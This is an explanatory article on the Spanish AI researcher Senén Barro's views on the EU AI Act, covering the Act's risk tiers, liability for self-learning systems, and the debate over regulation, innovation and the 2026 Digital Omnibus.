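# Senén Barro on the EU AI Act and the regulation of artificial intelligence

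## Who is Senén Barro, and what law is he commenting on?

Senén Barro is a Spanish artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who writes and speaks about how the law should treat AI. He comments on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. He considers binding limits on the uses of AI indispensable. He thinks clear rules can help innovation, but he leaves open whether the Act will do so, since much depends on how the authorities implement it.

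Barro states this position most fully in *¿Qué le pide la inteligencia artificial al derecho?* ("What does artificial intelligence ask of the law?"), which he signs with both surnames (Barro Ameneiro, 2025). He says there that he speaks as an AI researcher but not for his colleagues, many of whom see no need for clear legal limits.

### His work

Barro has taught at the University of Santiago de Compostela, in Galicia, since 1986 and has been full professor of artificial intelligence there since 1995. According to CiTIUS's *Curriculum Vitae Senén Barro Ameneiro*, he founded the university's Intelligent Systems Group in 1990, served as rector from 2002 to 2010, and became scientific director of CiTIUS, the university's research centre on intelligent technologies, in 2019. His group works on machine learning, fuzzy logic, language technology and explainable AI, which covers methods that let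 people see why a system gave a particular answer. One of his most cited papers, from 2014, examined whether the field needed the hundreds of classification methods it had produced. According to the CV, it concluded that there were too many methods of low value and that they used up public time and money.

He also helped to found two companies that grew out of research at the university. Situm Technologies, which began in 2014, sells software that locates a phone inside a large building, such as an airport or a hospital. InVerbis Analytics, which followed in December 2020, sells process mining, the analysis of an organisation's digital records to find out how work actually moves through it. Barro chaired the organising committee of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2020, when it was held online because of the pandemic, and again in 2024. In March 2026 he presented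 a book for general readers, which CiTIUS's *Can machines think?* describes as an essay on what AI is, how brains and computers differ, and how far machines can go in learning and deciding.

These roles give him several stakes in the law. The Act largely doesn't apply to his research, because it exempts systems that serve only scientific research and development. From 2019 to 2023 he coordinated NL4XAI, a €2.8 million European project on AI that explains itself in ordinary language, and he may gain from the Act because requiring explanations makes such work more useful. He also trains language models, including some for Galician, so the rules on training data affect his own centre.

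Founders see the costs of regulation because a young company that sells AI in Europe has to find out which duties apply to it and pay to meet them. Neither indoor positioning nor process mining is itself on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a process-mining tool built to evaluate individual employees probably would be. Since April 2026 Barro has also had a public role as chair of the advisory committee of the Ideas Lab at AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. He therefore has interests on both sides when he defends regulation, though he is not a lawyer whose work depends on it.

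### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act took more than three years to make. In *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en Europa*, the law professor Presno Linera traces it from the European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021, through amendments by the member states and the European Parliament, to the negotiations that settled the main disputes in December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July.

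The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, so the more harm a use of AI could do, the heavier the legal duties. Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU during the last negotiations, and La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI between Europe, Latin America* (2023) described the draft as setting obligations for providers and users according to the risk of each use case. The final text keeps that approach but calls professional users "deployers".

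The Act's top category is prohibited practices. CiTIUS's *Experts advocate for European AI regulation, but it must be "open* (2024) reports that Kilian Gross, a European Commission official who spoke at a debate during ECAI 2024, gave the example of systems that manipulate people with subliminal techniques. Article 5 of the Act bans such techniques only where they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it does not cover an advertisement that merely persuades.

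The next category is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet certain conditions. Some systems qualify because they are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Others qualify because the Act lists their purpose, in areas such as critical infrastructure, access to education, credit scoring and recruitment. Before selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, the provider must set up a process for managing risk, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow a person to oversee it and step in. The provider must then assess whether the system conforms to the Act. An employer who uses the software has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to supervise it and telling applicants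 about it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law.

Gross also gave emotion recognition as an example of a high-risk use. It generally is, but the Act prohibits it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Because the Act regulates how AI is used, the same software can be lawful in one setting and illegal in another.

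The Act sets transparency rules for a third group of systems. A chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and certain AI-generated content must carry a label, as the Xunta de Galicia's short guide to the law, *A lexislación europea para a Intelixencia Artificial*, explains. Most AI systems fall into none of these groups, including the guide's examples of spam filters and video games that use AI. The Act puts no special duty on these systems, though companies may adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

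General-purpose AI models have separate rules. Such a model, for instance a large language model like GPT-4, can do many different tasks, so nobody can judge its risk from a single intended use. This made these models hard to fit into a law based on uses, and the Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention them. Parliament added a definition of "foundation models" in June 2023, as Presno Linera recounts, and the December negotiations gave them their present name. Providers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act imposes further duties for the most powerful models because of their "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must test them for serious dangers, reduce the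 risks they find, protect the models against theft and report grave incidents.

Most duties under the Act fall on providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system in their work. Importers and distributors also have some duties. The Act covers companies outside the EU if they sell their systems there or if people use the systems' output there. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer and has no duties under it. The Act excludes military and national security uses. It also excludes foreign public authorities that use AI when they cooperate with European police or courts, provided certain safeguards are in place.

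The maximum fines follow the same scale of seriousness:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

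For a large company, the maximum fine is whichever figure is higher. A firm with a turnover of €1 billion that engaged in a prohibited practice could face a fine of up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum under the Act's general article on penalties is the lower figure. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000 for the same offence. This matters to any argument about how regulation affects small innovators, but companies must also pay for the paperwork that a high-risk system requires, even if they comply fully.

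### The 2025 article and its date

Barro's article appeared in the *Anuario de Filosofía del Derecho*, a Spanish yearbook of legal philosophy, but it predates its publication year. It began as a talk to the Spanish society for legal and political philosophy, which met in Santiago on 21 and 22 March 2024. The meeting opened eight days after Parliament's vote. In the talk Barro asked what technology wants from the law, and in the printed version he replaced "technology" with "artificial intelligence". He revised the text after the meeting, since the latest dated source he cites is a newspaper report of 30 April 2024 on a copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He was therefore commenting on a law that Parliament had approved but that had not yet been published in the Official Journal. Companies did not yet have to comply with any part of it, and the Digital Omnibus was still a year and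 a half away.

Barro reviews several definitions of AI and quotes one as the Act's own, saying that it will determine where the law applies. Because the article is early, he quotes the wording that member states had agreed in late 2022, which describes a system that operates with "elements of autonomy" and uses techniques based on machine learning or on logic and knowledge. Article 3 of the final Act drops the list of techniques and closely follows the definition of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. That definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Barro discusses the OECD's version separately and finds it not especially apt. Quoting the earlier wording does little harm to his argument, since he expects no definition to be final and wants the law to regulate uses of AI anyway, but the Act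 itself is the better source on its scope.

Barro himself defines a system as having some degree of artificial intelligence when it shows significant autonomy and richness of behaviour in complex, changing settings, can learn from experience, and/or is highly competent at solving problems in specialised fields of human knowledge. This definition suits researchers who think of intelligence as a matter of degree, but a court would find it harder to use because it would have to decide how much autonomy is "significant" before it knew whether the law applied.

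Barro Ameneiro then addresses his requests to legal scholars and practitioners, who, he acknowledges, do not have the final word on legislation. He asks for collaboration between lawyers and AI specialists, a clear and flexible legal framework, a definition of who is liable when AI does harm, education in AI for lawyers and in law for AI specialists, protection of research and innovation, international harmonisation of rules, and help in informing the public. Finally, he asks lawyers to put more questions to the people who build AI.

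### His commentary in order of date

Barro was publicly involved in the subject well before that talk. In October 2021, less than six months after the Commission's proposal, his centre held three days of meetings in Santiago and online. CiTIUS's *European AI Regulation Week* lists panels on the social and economic impact of regulation, on explainable AI as a way to build trust, and on unbiased AI in keeping with European values. The organisers expected the law, if adopted as proposed, to be the most restrictive of its kind in the world. In the announcement, CiTIUS's *Next week, Santiago will host an event on the regulation*, Barro said that the law would affect people as consumers and employees, as well as companies, public administrations and "even research in this field". He said this created a responsibility to be informed and to take part in the debate, but he did not say there whether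 he thought the law was a good one.

By March 2024, in his talk to the legal philosophers, Barro was defending legal limits outright. That summer he, Luca Nannini and three other colleagues published a paper in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, an engineering journal, on how to put explainable AI into practice under EU rules. In October 2024 ECAI was held in Santiago, with more than 1,600 delegates, and its programme included the debate at which Gross spoke. The other speakers held views close to Barro's. Beatriz Alvargonzález Largo, an economic adviser to the Commission, wanted certainty for the market and rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The centre's report of the debate does not quote Barro, so these remarks cannot be taken as his own views.

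The yearbook article followed in 2025 and the book on thinking machines in March 2026. A month later, at the presentation of the Ideas Lab in A Coruña, he spoke of trustworthy development aimed at the common good, CiTIUS reported. He has also written much more for the general public. According to his CV of July 2025, he produced more than 450 articles for the press, social media and other outreach over ten years, but the CV doesn't list them or say how many deal with regulation. The yearbook article is still where he gives his reasons at length, and he formed those reasons before anyone could see how the Act worked in practice.

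## Why does he want binding law on the uses of AI?

Barro wants AI to do as much good as possible for as many people as possible, and he calls legal limits on its uses indispensable to that. He doubts that companies will limit themselves, and he wants a law that can limit them without going out of date every few years.

### Ethics codes and law

Barro Ameneiro thinks an ethical framework for AI is worth having, but he says it must not replace law on anything that people consider essential. Many companies have set up AI ethics committees and paid for reports, seminars and conferences. In many cases, he says, this has been only ethics washing, publicising ethical commitments instead of accepting real constraints.

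His one example is an AI ethics board that Google created amid controversy and soon abolished. Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April. By then, more than two thousand employees had signed a petition against one member, the head of a conservative think tank. They objected to who sat on the board, so the episode is weak evidence that Google meant the board only for show. It better shows that a voluntary body does little to bind the company that creates it. Google could close the council within ten days without anyone's permission, whereas a company cannot cancel a legal duty that way.

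Carme Artigas, who led the final negotiations on the Act for the member states as Spain's secretary of state for AI, goes further. In *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, Artigas (2026) argues that the industry had known about its risks for years while avoiding supervision. She has a stake in the law she negotiated, but if she is right, telling companies more about the risks would not have been enough to make them act.

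Companies can also influence binding law. Presno Linera (2025), in *Il Regolamento europeo sull’intelligenza artificiale*, observes that technology companies put pressure on the negotiation of the Act. Barro's argument still holds, because a law binds even the companies that lobbied against it, but lobbying may leave the law weaker than the public was promised.

### The colleagues who disagree

Barro doesn't say why so many of his colleagues see no need for clear legal limits. Later in the article he answers two common objections, though he attributes neither to these colleagues. One is that regulation is the worst thing for innovation. The other is that nobody should limit the development of AI, or that limits would achieve little, which people express with a Spanish proverb about the futility of putting gates on open country.

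The objection that limits would achieve little is strong for anonymous individuals but weak for organisations, which bear nearly all the duties under the Act. A bank that scores loan applicants has an address and keeps records, and the authorities can fine it. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home to write fraudulent emails is much harder to find.

A researcher can reject a pause in AI development and still accept limits on how AI is used, as Barro does. El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023), published shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, included the view that halting development is not the solution. Público's *Expertos internacionales respaldan la regulación de la IA frente a los tecno-oligarcas* (2026) reports that a group called the International Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence also backed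 regulation and called for transparent AI centred on human rights. Neither article shows what most AI researchers think.

### Duties that follow the use

Barro points out that a sweet doesn't have to meet the same rules as a medicine, and he applies the same reasoning to software. He argues that a basic word processor doesn't need rules as extensive as those for a chatbot that people with psychological problems use. Both programs handle text and could even run on the same language model, but a mistake by the chatbot could do far more harm.

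He also wants to regulate uses because the technology changes so fast. He compares Intel's 4004 chip of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors, with a new Nvidia chip that had about 200 billion, nearly a hundred million times as many. He adds that even AI researchers failed to foresee the boom in generative AI. If the law named the technical means, legislators would have to keep rewriting it, so he wants it to regulate uses and the criteria each use must meet. For example, a rule that recruitment software must be accurate still makes sense when the software changes from a simple statistical formula to a language model. He thinks the Act follows this approach, "at least in spirit".

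His example of the chatbot shows a gap in the Act. The Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device and probably a high-risk system. If the company instead sells it as a friendly companion, it is usually not high-risk, even if depressed people turn to it. The company must still tell users that they are talking to a machine, and it must not exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Barro speaks of a chatbot that vulnerable people *use*, whatever the seller says it is for, so applying his principle would require more protection than the Act gives.

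One remedy is to look at the decisions of the people behind the product. Carlos López Blanco, a former Spanish secretary of state for telecommunications, argues in *La inteligencia artificial* (2026) that the risks lie in the judgement of those who design, launch and manage AI, so regulation should address people and not algorithms. In the case of the companion chatbot, a regulator could ask what its makers knew about their users and what they did about it.

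### The exception for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't fit Barro's principle. Providers have duties regardless of how their models are used, and the heaviest duties depend on a technical threshold of 10^25 training operations. Barro doesn't discuss these rules in his article, although they were in the text that Parliament had approved the week before his talk.

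Lawmakers added them because the Commission's draft, although it regulated uses, had itself gone out of date when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and needed rewriting. Barrio (2023) explains in *Novedades en la tramitación del próximo reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial* that Parliament's response the following June went beyond foundation models. Parliament also wanted general principles for all AI systems and a duty to disclose AI-generated content.

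There is also a practical reason for the exception. A ten-person company that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model cannot realistically test whether that model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, and it cannot stop thieves from copying the model from the developer's servers. The developer can do both, and needs to start before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

The threshold supports Barro's warning about technical detail. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The count also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question, although using more can improve the answer. As chips get cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer among the most capable.

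The Act allows for some of this. The figure creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of business users, and can change the threshold without reopening the whole law. The rule contradicts "regulate uses, not technology" as a general principle, but it also illustrates Barro's point, because someone has to keep the number up to date. His principle works well for software with a known purpose, but less well for a model that poses dangers before anyone has decided what to use it for.

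### What counts as AI

Any law on AI also has to define it. Barro discusses three official definitions, prefers none and adds his own. The table includes the Act's final definition, which he does not quote.

| Definition | What makes a system AI | Techniques named | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2018 | It behaves intelligently: it analyses its surroundings and acts with some autonomy towards specific goals | None | Not mentioned |
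| Member states' draft of the Act, 2022 | It has elements of autonomy and infers how to reach given objectives | Machine learning, or logic and knowledge | Only as a technique |
| OECD, 2023 | It infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions | None | Systems differ in how far they adapt after release |
| Final Act, Article 3(1) | Almost the same as the OECD's, with "varying levels of autonomy" | None | A system may adapt after release |
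| Barro | It has significant autonomy and rich behaviour in complex, changing settings, can learn from experience, and/or is highly competent in a specialised field | None | One of the possible signs |

Barro credits the first definition to the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission. But the wording is older than the group's December 2018 paper. *Inteligencia artificial (IA) y derechos humanos* quotes the definition's passage on software and hardware from a Commission communication published earlier that year.

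His other slip was to quote the 2022 draft's definition as the Act's own. This matters more here because the draft lists techniques, the kind of technical detail he wants to keep out of the law. The final text drops the list and so comes closer to his principle, even though it follows the OECD wording that he criticises without saying why.

Barro's own definition would also cover different systems from the Act's. An old chess program that searches through possible moves and scores them with rules its programmers wrote by hand is highly competent in a specialised field. That may be enough for Barro to count it as AI, although his "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one sign suffices. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 put such a program outside the Act's definition. Few people would want heavy duties on a chess program, but a broad definition does little harm as long as the duties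 depend on how a system is used.

### Research and explanation

Barro wants the law to limit uses of AI, which can leave most research alone, so he supports the Act's research exemption. A university team can train a network on stored X-rays without meeting the Act's duties, but the exemption ends when a hospital starts using the network to diagnose its patients. The exemption also doesn't cover testing a product in real-world conditions before its sale.

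Barro still wants researchers to follow the law closely, because legal demands affect which research is useful. He argues that if a diagnostic system has to explain its answers, someone must first find out how to make today's opaque neural networks more transparent. He has an interest in this example. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a €1.2 million university chair in applied precision medicine, of which he was principal researcher from September 2024 to the end of 2025.

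The Act requires less explanation than his example suggests. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the people who use it, here the doctors, to interpret its output and use it properly. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, but only if the system's purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. That list includes ranking emergency patients by urgency. Software that reads scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because of that list, so the patient doesn't get this right.

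Even where the law requires an explanation, engineers have to decide what counts as one. A common method colours the parts of a scan that most affected the network's answer. The doctor can then see that the network responded to a shadow on the lung rather than a label in the corner of the image, but not why it classified the shadow as a tumour. A patient may need a sentence in ordinary language, while an inspector may need test results from thousands of cases. The paper that Barro wrote with Nannini and three others in 2024 dealt with how to turn legal requirements into working methods. Its title refers to the EU's "regulatory ecosystem", which includes other laws besides the AI Act. Data protection law, for instance, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions.

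### Conscious machines

Barro also believes that AI systems may one day have some kind of consciousness, though no laboratory has shown that any do. He thinks the law should face this possibility and asks lawyers to consider it. In his view it is too early to regulate, because "science fiction is not regulated", but not too early to think about the question in the abstract. The phrase comes from the title of an opinion piece on elDiario.es, *No se regula la ciencia ficción*, which he cites only by its web address.

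Some scholars, such as Aguilar Blanc (2023) in *El despertar de las máquinas*, have already begun to consider the rights and moral status of AI. Telos' *¿Estamos preparados para detectar la consciencia en las máquinas?* raises the question of whether scientists could detect consciousness in a machine if it arose, which supports Barro's caution. Until they can, judges applying a law that protected conscious machines would have no way to tell which machines it covered.

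Legal status does not require consciousness, since a company can own property and pay damages without feeling anything. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed this, so a person or company still has to pay when a machine causes harm.

### A car that keeps learning

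Barro uses two examples about self-driving cars to raise the problem of who should pay. A human driver who meets a sudden obstacle has no time to decide consciously, but a self-driving car can select a response almost instantly, so its designers have to settle in advance how it will behave. Barro doesn't want each manufacturer to apply its own criteria. EU approval rules for automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, already prohibit weighing people by their personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk.

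In his second example, the car keeps learning after its sale, perhaps for its whole working life. He asks who is liable if this learning makes the car perform worse or behave abnormally. He leaves the question open and warns that unclear rules will bring more lawsuits.

The problem is close to his own research. His recent papers include work on continual learning, in which a system keeps training on new data, and on detecting when the patterns it has learned no longer hold. He also co-wrote a chapter on federated learning in Funcas' *Ingeniería de la IA responsable* (2026). In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and share only the resulting changes to a common model. If cars were trained this way, one car could make a mistake because of data from hundreds of others, and an investigator would struggle to trace the cause.

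Suppose a car learns from months on quiet roads that pedestrians rarely step out, and begins to brake later. A year after its sale, it hits someone. The EU's 1985 product liability directive makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. But the manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, and this manufacturer could argue that the car braked properly when it left the factory.

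The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, largely removes that way of avoiding liability. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The manufacturer cannot rely on the car's good condition at sale if the defect comes from software it still controls, and being able to send updates counts as control. The directive's explanatory preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. In most cases, then, the answer to Barro's question is the manufacturer. Parliament approved the directive on 12 March 2024, nine days before the conference where he spoke.

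The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars on sale before then normally stay under the old rules. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect that is likely but too technically complex to prove. The manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the car gets worse but hurts nobody, the buyer has to complain to the seller under consumer law.

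The AI Act adds little in this case because it leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle legislation. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022 (also cited in Suarez Puga, 2026, *¿Regular para innovar?*), would have helped people whose non-contractual claims depend on someone's fault. Under it, if a taxi company had ignored warnings that its cars were braking late, a court could have ordered the company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that its negligence had led to the car's behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so such claims depend on national law.

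The withdrawal matters most for harms that the product directive doesn't cover. That directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. If recruitment software learns after its sale to reject older applicants, those applicants have usually suffered none of these harms and must rely on discrimination law.

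## Does he think regulation holds Europe back against the United States and China?

Barro doesn't accept that regulation in itself holds Europe back. He disagrees with the common claim that it is the worst thing for innovation, or at least says this isn't categorically true. He considers regulatory uncertainty one of the main obstacles to innovation, meaning uncertainty about which rules will apply, when, and how the authorities will interpret them. A company can plan around a strict rule it understands more easily than around one that may change next year or that nobody can yet interpret.

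This is a modest claim, since regulation could do a lot of harm without being the worst thing for innovation. Barro concedes that people have more room to research and innovate if limits are wide as well as clear and don't restrict needlessly. Clarity alone isn't enough, because a ban on all medical AI would be clear and would end innovation in that field. He wants lawyers to work out a compromise with everyone involved, including researchers at the frontier. He also acknowledges that the details of the AI Act could strangle progress.

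At this point he cites an essay by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone, *Governments Must Shape AI's Future*, but he gives no figures on how regulation affects investment or new companies. He gives figures only when he discusses a saying about the three powers.

### "The US innovates, China copies and Europe regulates"

Barro says that none of the three parts of this saying fits the facts, and he worries that repeating it could make it a self-fulfilling prophecy. He says China stopped merely copying long ago, though it still watches what others do. To show that the United States regulates too, he reports that members of Congress introduced 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before. He adds that 32 countries enacted at least one AI-related law between 2016 and 2023, and that parliamentary records in 80 countries mentioned AI more than two thousand times in 2023.

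He copied the numbers correctly from *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). But a bill is only a proposal, and Congress passed just one AI-related bill in 2023. The 32 countries come from a sample of 128, and the other 96 had passed no AI-related laws. Across the whole sample, the number of new laws fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023. Stanford HAI rated only two of those 28 as fundamentally about AI and another 18 as containing significant AI policy. The remaining eight mention AI in passing. The count also includes laws that restrict nobody, such as a 2022 US act that requires AI training for some federal employees.

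Barro's reasoning is better than his evidence. If other countries regulate and still innovate, then regulation alone cannot explain why Europe is behind. To show this, he needs examples of rules that bind companies. The American states would have been a better example than Congress, because in 2023 they passed 38 AI-related laws out of 150 proposals. He also gives no examples of European innovation, although the saying's criticism is that Europe regulates *instead of* innovating.

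Regulation in both countries has changed since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the US federal government turned towards deregulation in 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. But the states passed 150 AI-related laws that year, including a Californian one that requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. China passed only one AI-related law between 2016 and 2025 by the same count, but its regulators issue binding rules directly. They introduced rules on deepfakes in January 2023 and on generative AI that August, and in March 2025 they made labels on AI-generated content compulsory. China's rules therefore support Barro's argument better than the American bills do.

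### The case that European rules cost competitiveness

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case against Europe's rules in his September 2024 report on competitiveness for the Commission. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He reported that more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment. He also warned that the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, overlap and could contradict each other. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

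The gap that worries Barro is large. García Mexía (2025), in *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación*, reports that 61 of the world's 100 biggest technology companies are American, ten are Chinese and nine are from the EU. Over the ten years to December 2024, AI start-ups in the United States and China raised more than $860 billion, over twice as much as those in all other countries combined. García Mexía, who heads digital law at a large commercial law firm, tries to explain Europe's trouble catching up by looking at how it regulates.

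These figures measure the gap but don't show what caused it. The AI Act cannot have caused much of it, because its first duties applied only in February 2025, after the ten years had ended. Older laws could have contributed, and the obvious candidate is the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Barro thinks the EU was right to lead the way with that law.

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act come from the Commission's 2021 assessment. It assumed a high-risk system that costs about €170,000, and put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking conformity, or roughly 5% to 9% of the price in total. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, that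 is 10% to 16% of a year's sales before it has sold any high-risk systems. The Act lets very small firms set up a simpler quality management system, and most AI software isn't high-risk. Still, costs like these favour companies that already have a compliance department.

European users have also had to wait for products. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, about five months after their American release, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Meta delayed its AI assistant until March 2025 after the Irish data protection authority objected to its plans for training on users' posts. Neither delay came from the AI Act. In July 2024 Meta also said it would keep out of the EU a new model that handles images as well as text, because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Meta had an interest in blaming the regulators,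 but its complaint about uncertainty is what Barro would expect.

The usual reply is that capital, market size and computing power matter more. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI. Britain makes a useful comparison because it has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, though it kept a version of the GDPR. Private AI investment there was about $4.5 billion in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States. China attracted only about $9 billion that year, under tighter rules on content than Europe's, and still produced DeepSeek. García Mexía describes that model as comparable to the leading American ones, with a training cost of barely six million dollars. (The figure covers only the final training run, not the research, staff and chips behind it.)

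Europe does better in public-sector computing power than its reputation suggests. By 2025, Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers, compared with 41 in North America and 85 in China. But private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity, and the number of machines is a poor guide to their size.

The EU also has about 450 million people, a point that *Innovación y protección en la difícil senda regulatoria de la IA* (Alameda Castillo, 2026) attributes to Germany's finance minister. But a start-up has to sell to them in two dozen languages and under 27 systems of company and tax law. People who quote Draghi's report against regulation often leave out that he put much of the blame on this fragmentation and on scarce capital, and that he called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year.

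Capital and regulation aren't separate causes, though, because investors look at the rules before they invest. The evidence is consistent with European rules slowing innovation somewhat, but less than the shortage of capital does, and with older laws having slowed it more than the AI Act so far. That is compatible with what Barro says, unless he is read as saying that regulation doesn't slow innovation at all.

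### The Digital Omnibus as a test

The Digital Omnibus is one way to test Barro's point about uncertainty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) came out on 19 November, less than nine months before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable as follows.

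| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices in the 2024 text | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators of synthetic content already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| New bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
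| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient. It also moved machinery from the Act's main system to separate machinery law. Companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized now face the lower of the two maximum fines for most breaches, though not for prohibited practices. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it as the Act had required.

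Lawmakers gave practical reasons for the postponement. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The standards matter because the Act states its requirements broadly. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants can't tell from this how many errors the software may make or how to count them. A harmonised standard specifies these details, and the authorities presume that a company that follows it complies with the law.

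This supports Barro, since the trouble came from not knowing how to comply. But it also shows that the clarity and flexibility he wants from the law can conflict. When a law leaves out the technical detail, as he recommends, someone else has to supply it, and companies face uncertainty until that work is finished, as they did in this case.

Postponement did not help much at first. From November 2025, the makers of that recruitment software had to guess whether the August deadline would hold. If they spent money on compliance and the deadline moved, competitors who had waited would have an advantage. If they waited and it didn't move, they would be selling illegally. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators failed to reach an agreement expected in late April 2026 because they disagreed about the list of regulated products. The new law took effect six days before the old deadline.

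Companies have had more certainty about dates since July. The Commission first wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to its own decision that the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for.

Companies know less about what they will have to do. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law, and until September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment software apply, to publish guidance on monitoring systems after their sale. It can also relax some duties for products that already face equivalent requirements under other laws. The Omnibus doesn't settle the rest of EU digital law either. As Alameda Castillo pointed out in October 2026, the half of the package that would amend the GDPR was still a proposal.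 The timetable can hold, since the transparency rules started on time and, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission published guidelines for them.

The longer wait also exempts more systems. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Recruitment software that reaches the market in November 2027 can therefore be exempt for years. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

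The fixed dates may also lack credibility, because a legislature that has postponed a law once may do it again. Colorado, too, pushed back key dates in its 2024 AI law to gain time for revisions. Barro's article predates the Omnibus, but by his standard the fixed dates are an improvement on the months before July 2026. They will reduce uncertainty much more if the standards arrive well before December 2027.

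### Who sets the direction of research

Barro worries more about large companies than about the burden of regulation. He says that big technology firms, particularly American ones, control the markets and also define the future of AI, because the research they choose to do now will decide what people consume later. He doesn't think they aim for the common good or for a variety of approaches. He argues that concentrating too much power and too many resources in a few firms could itself stifle innovation.

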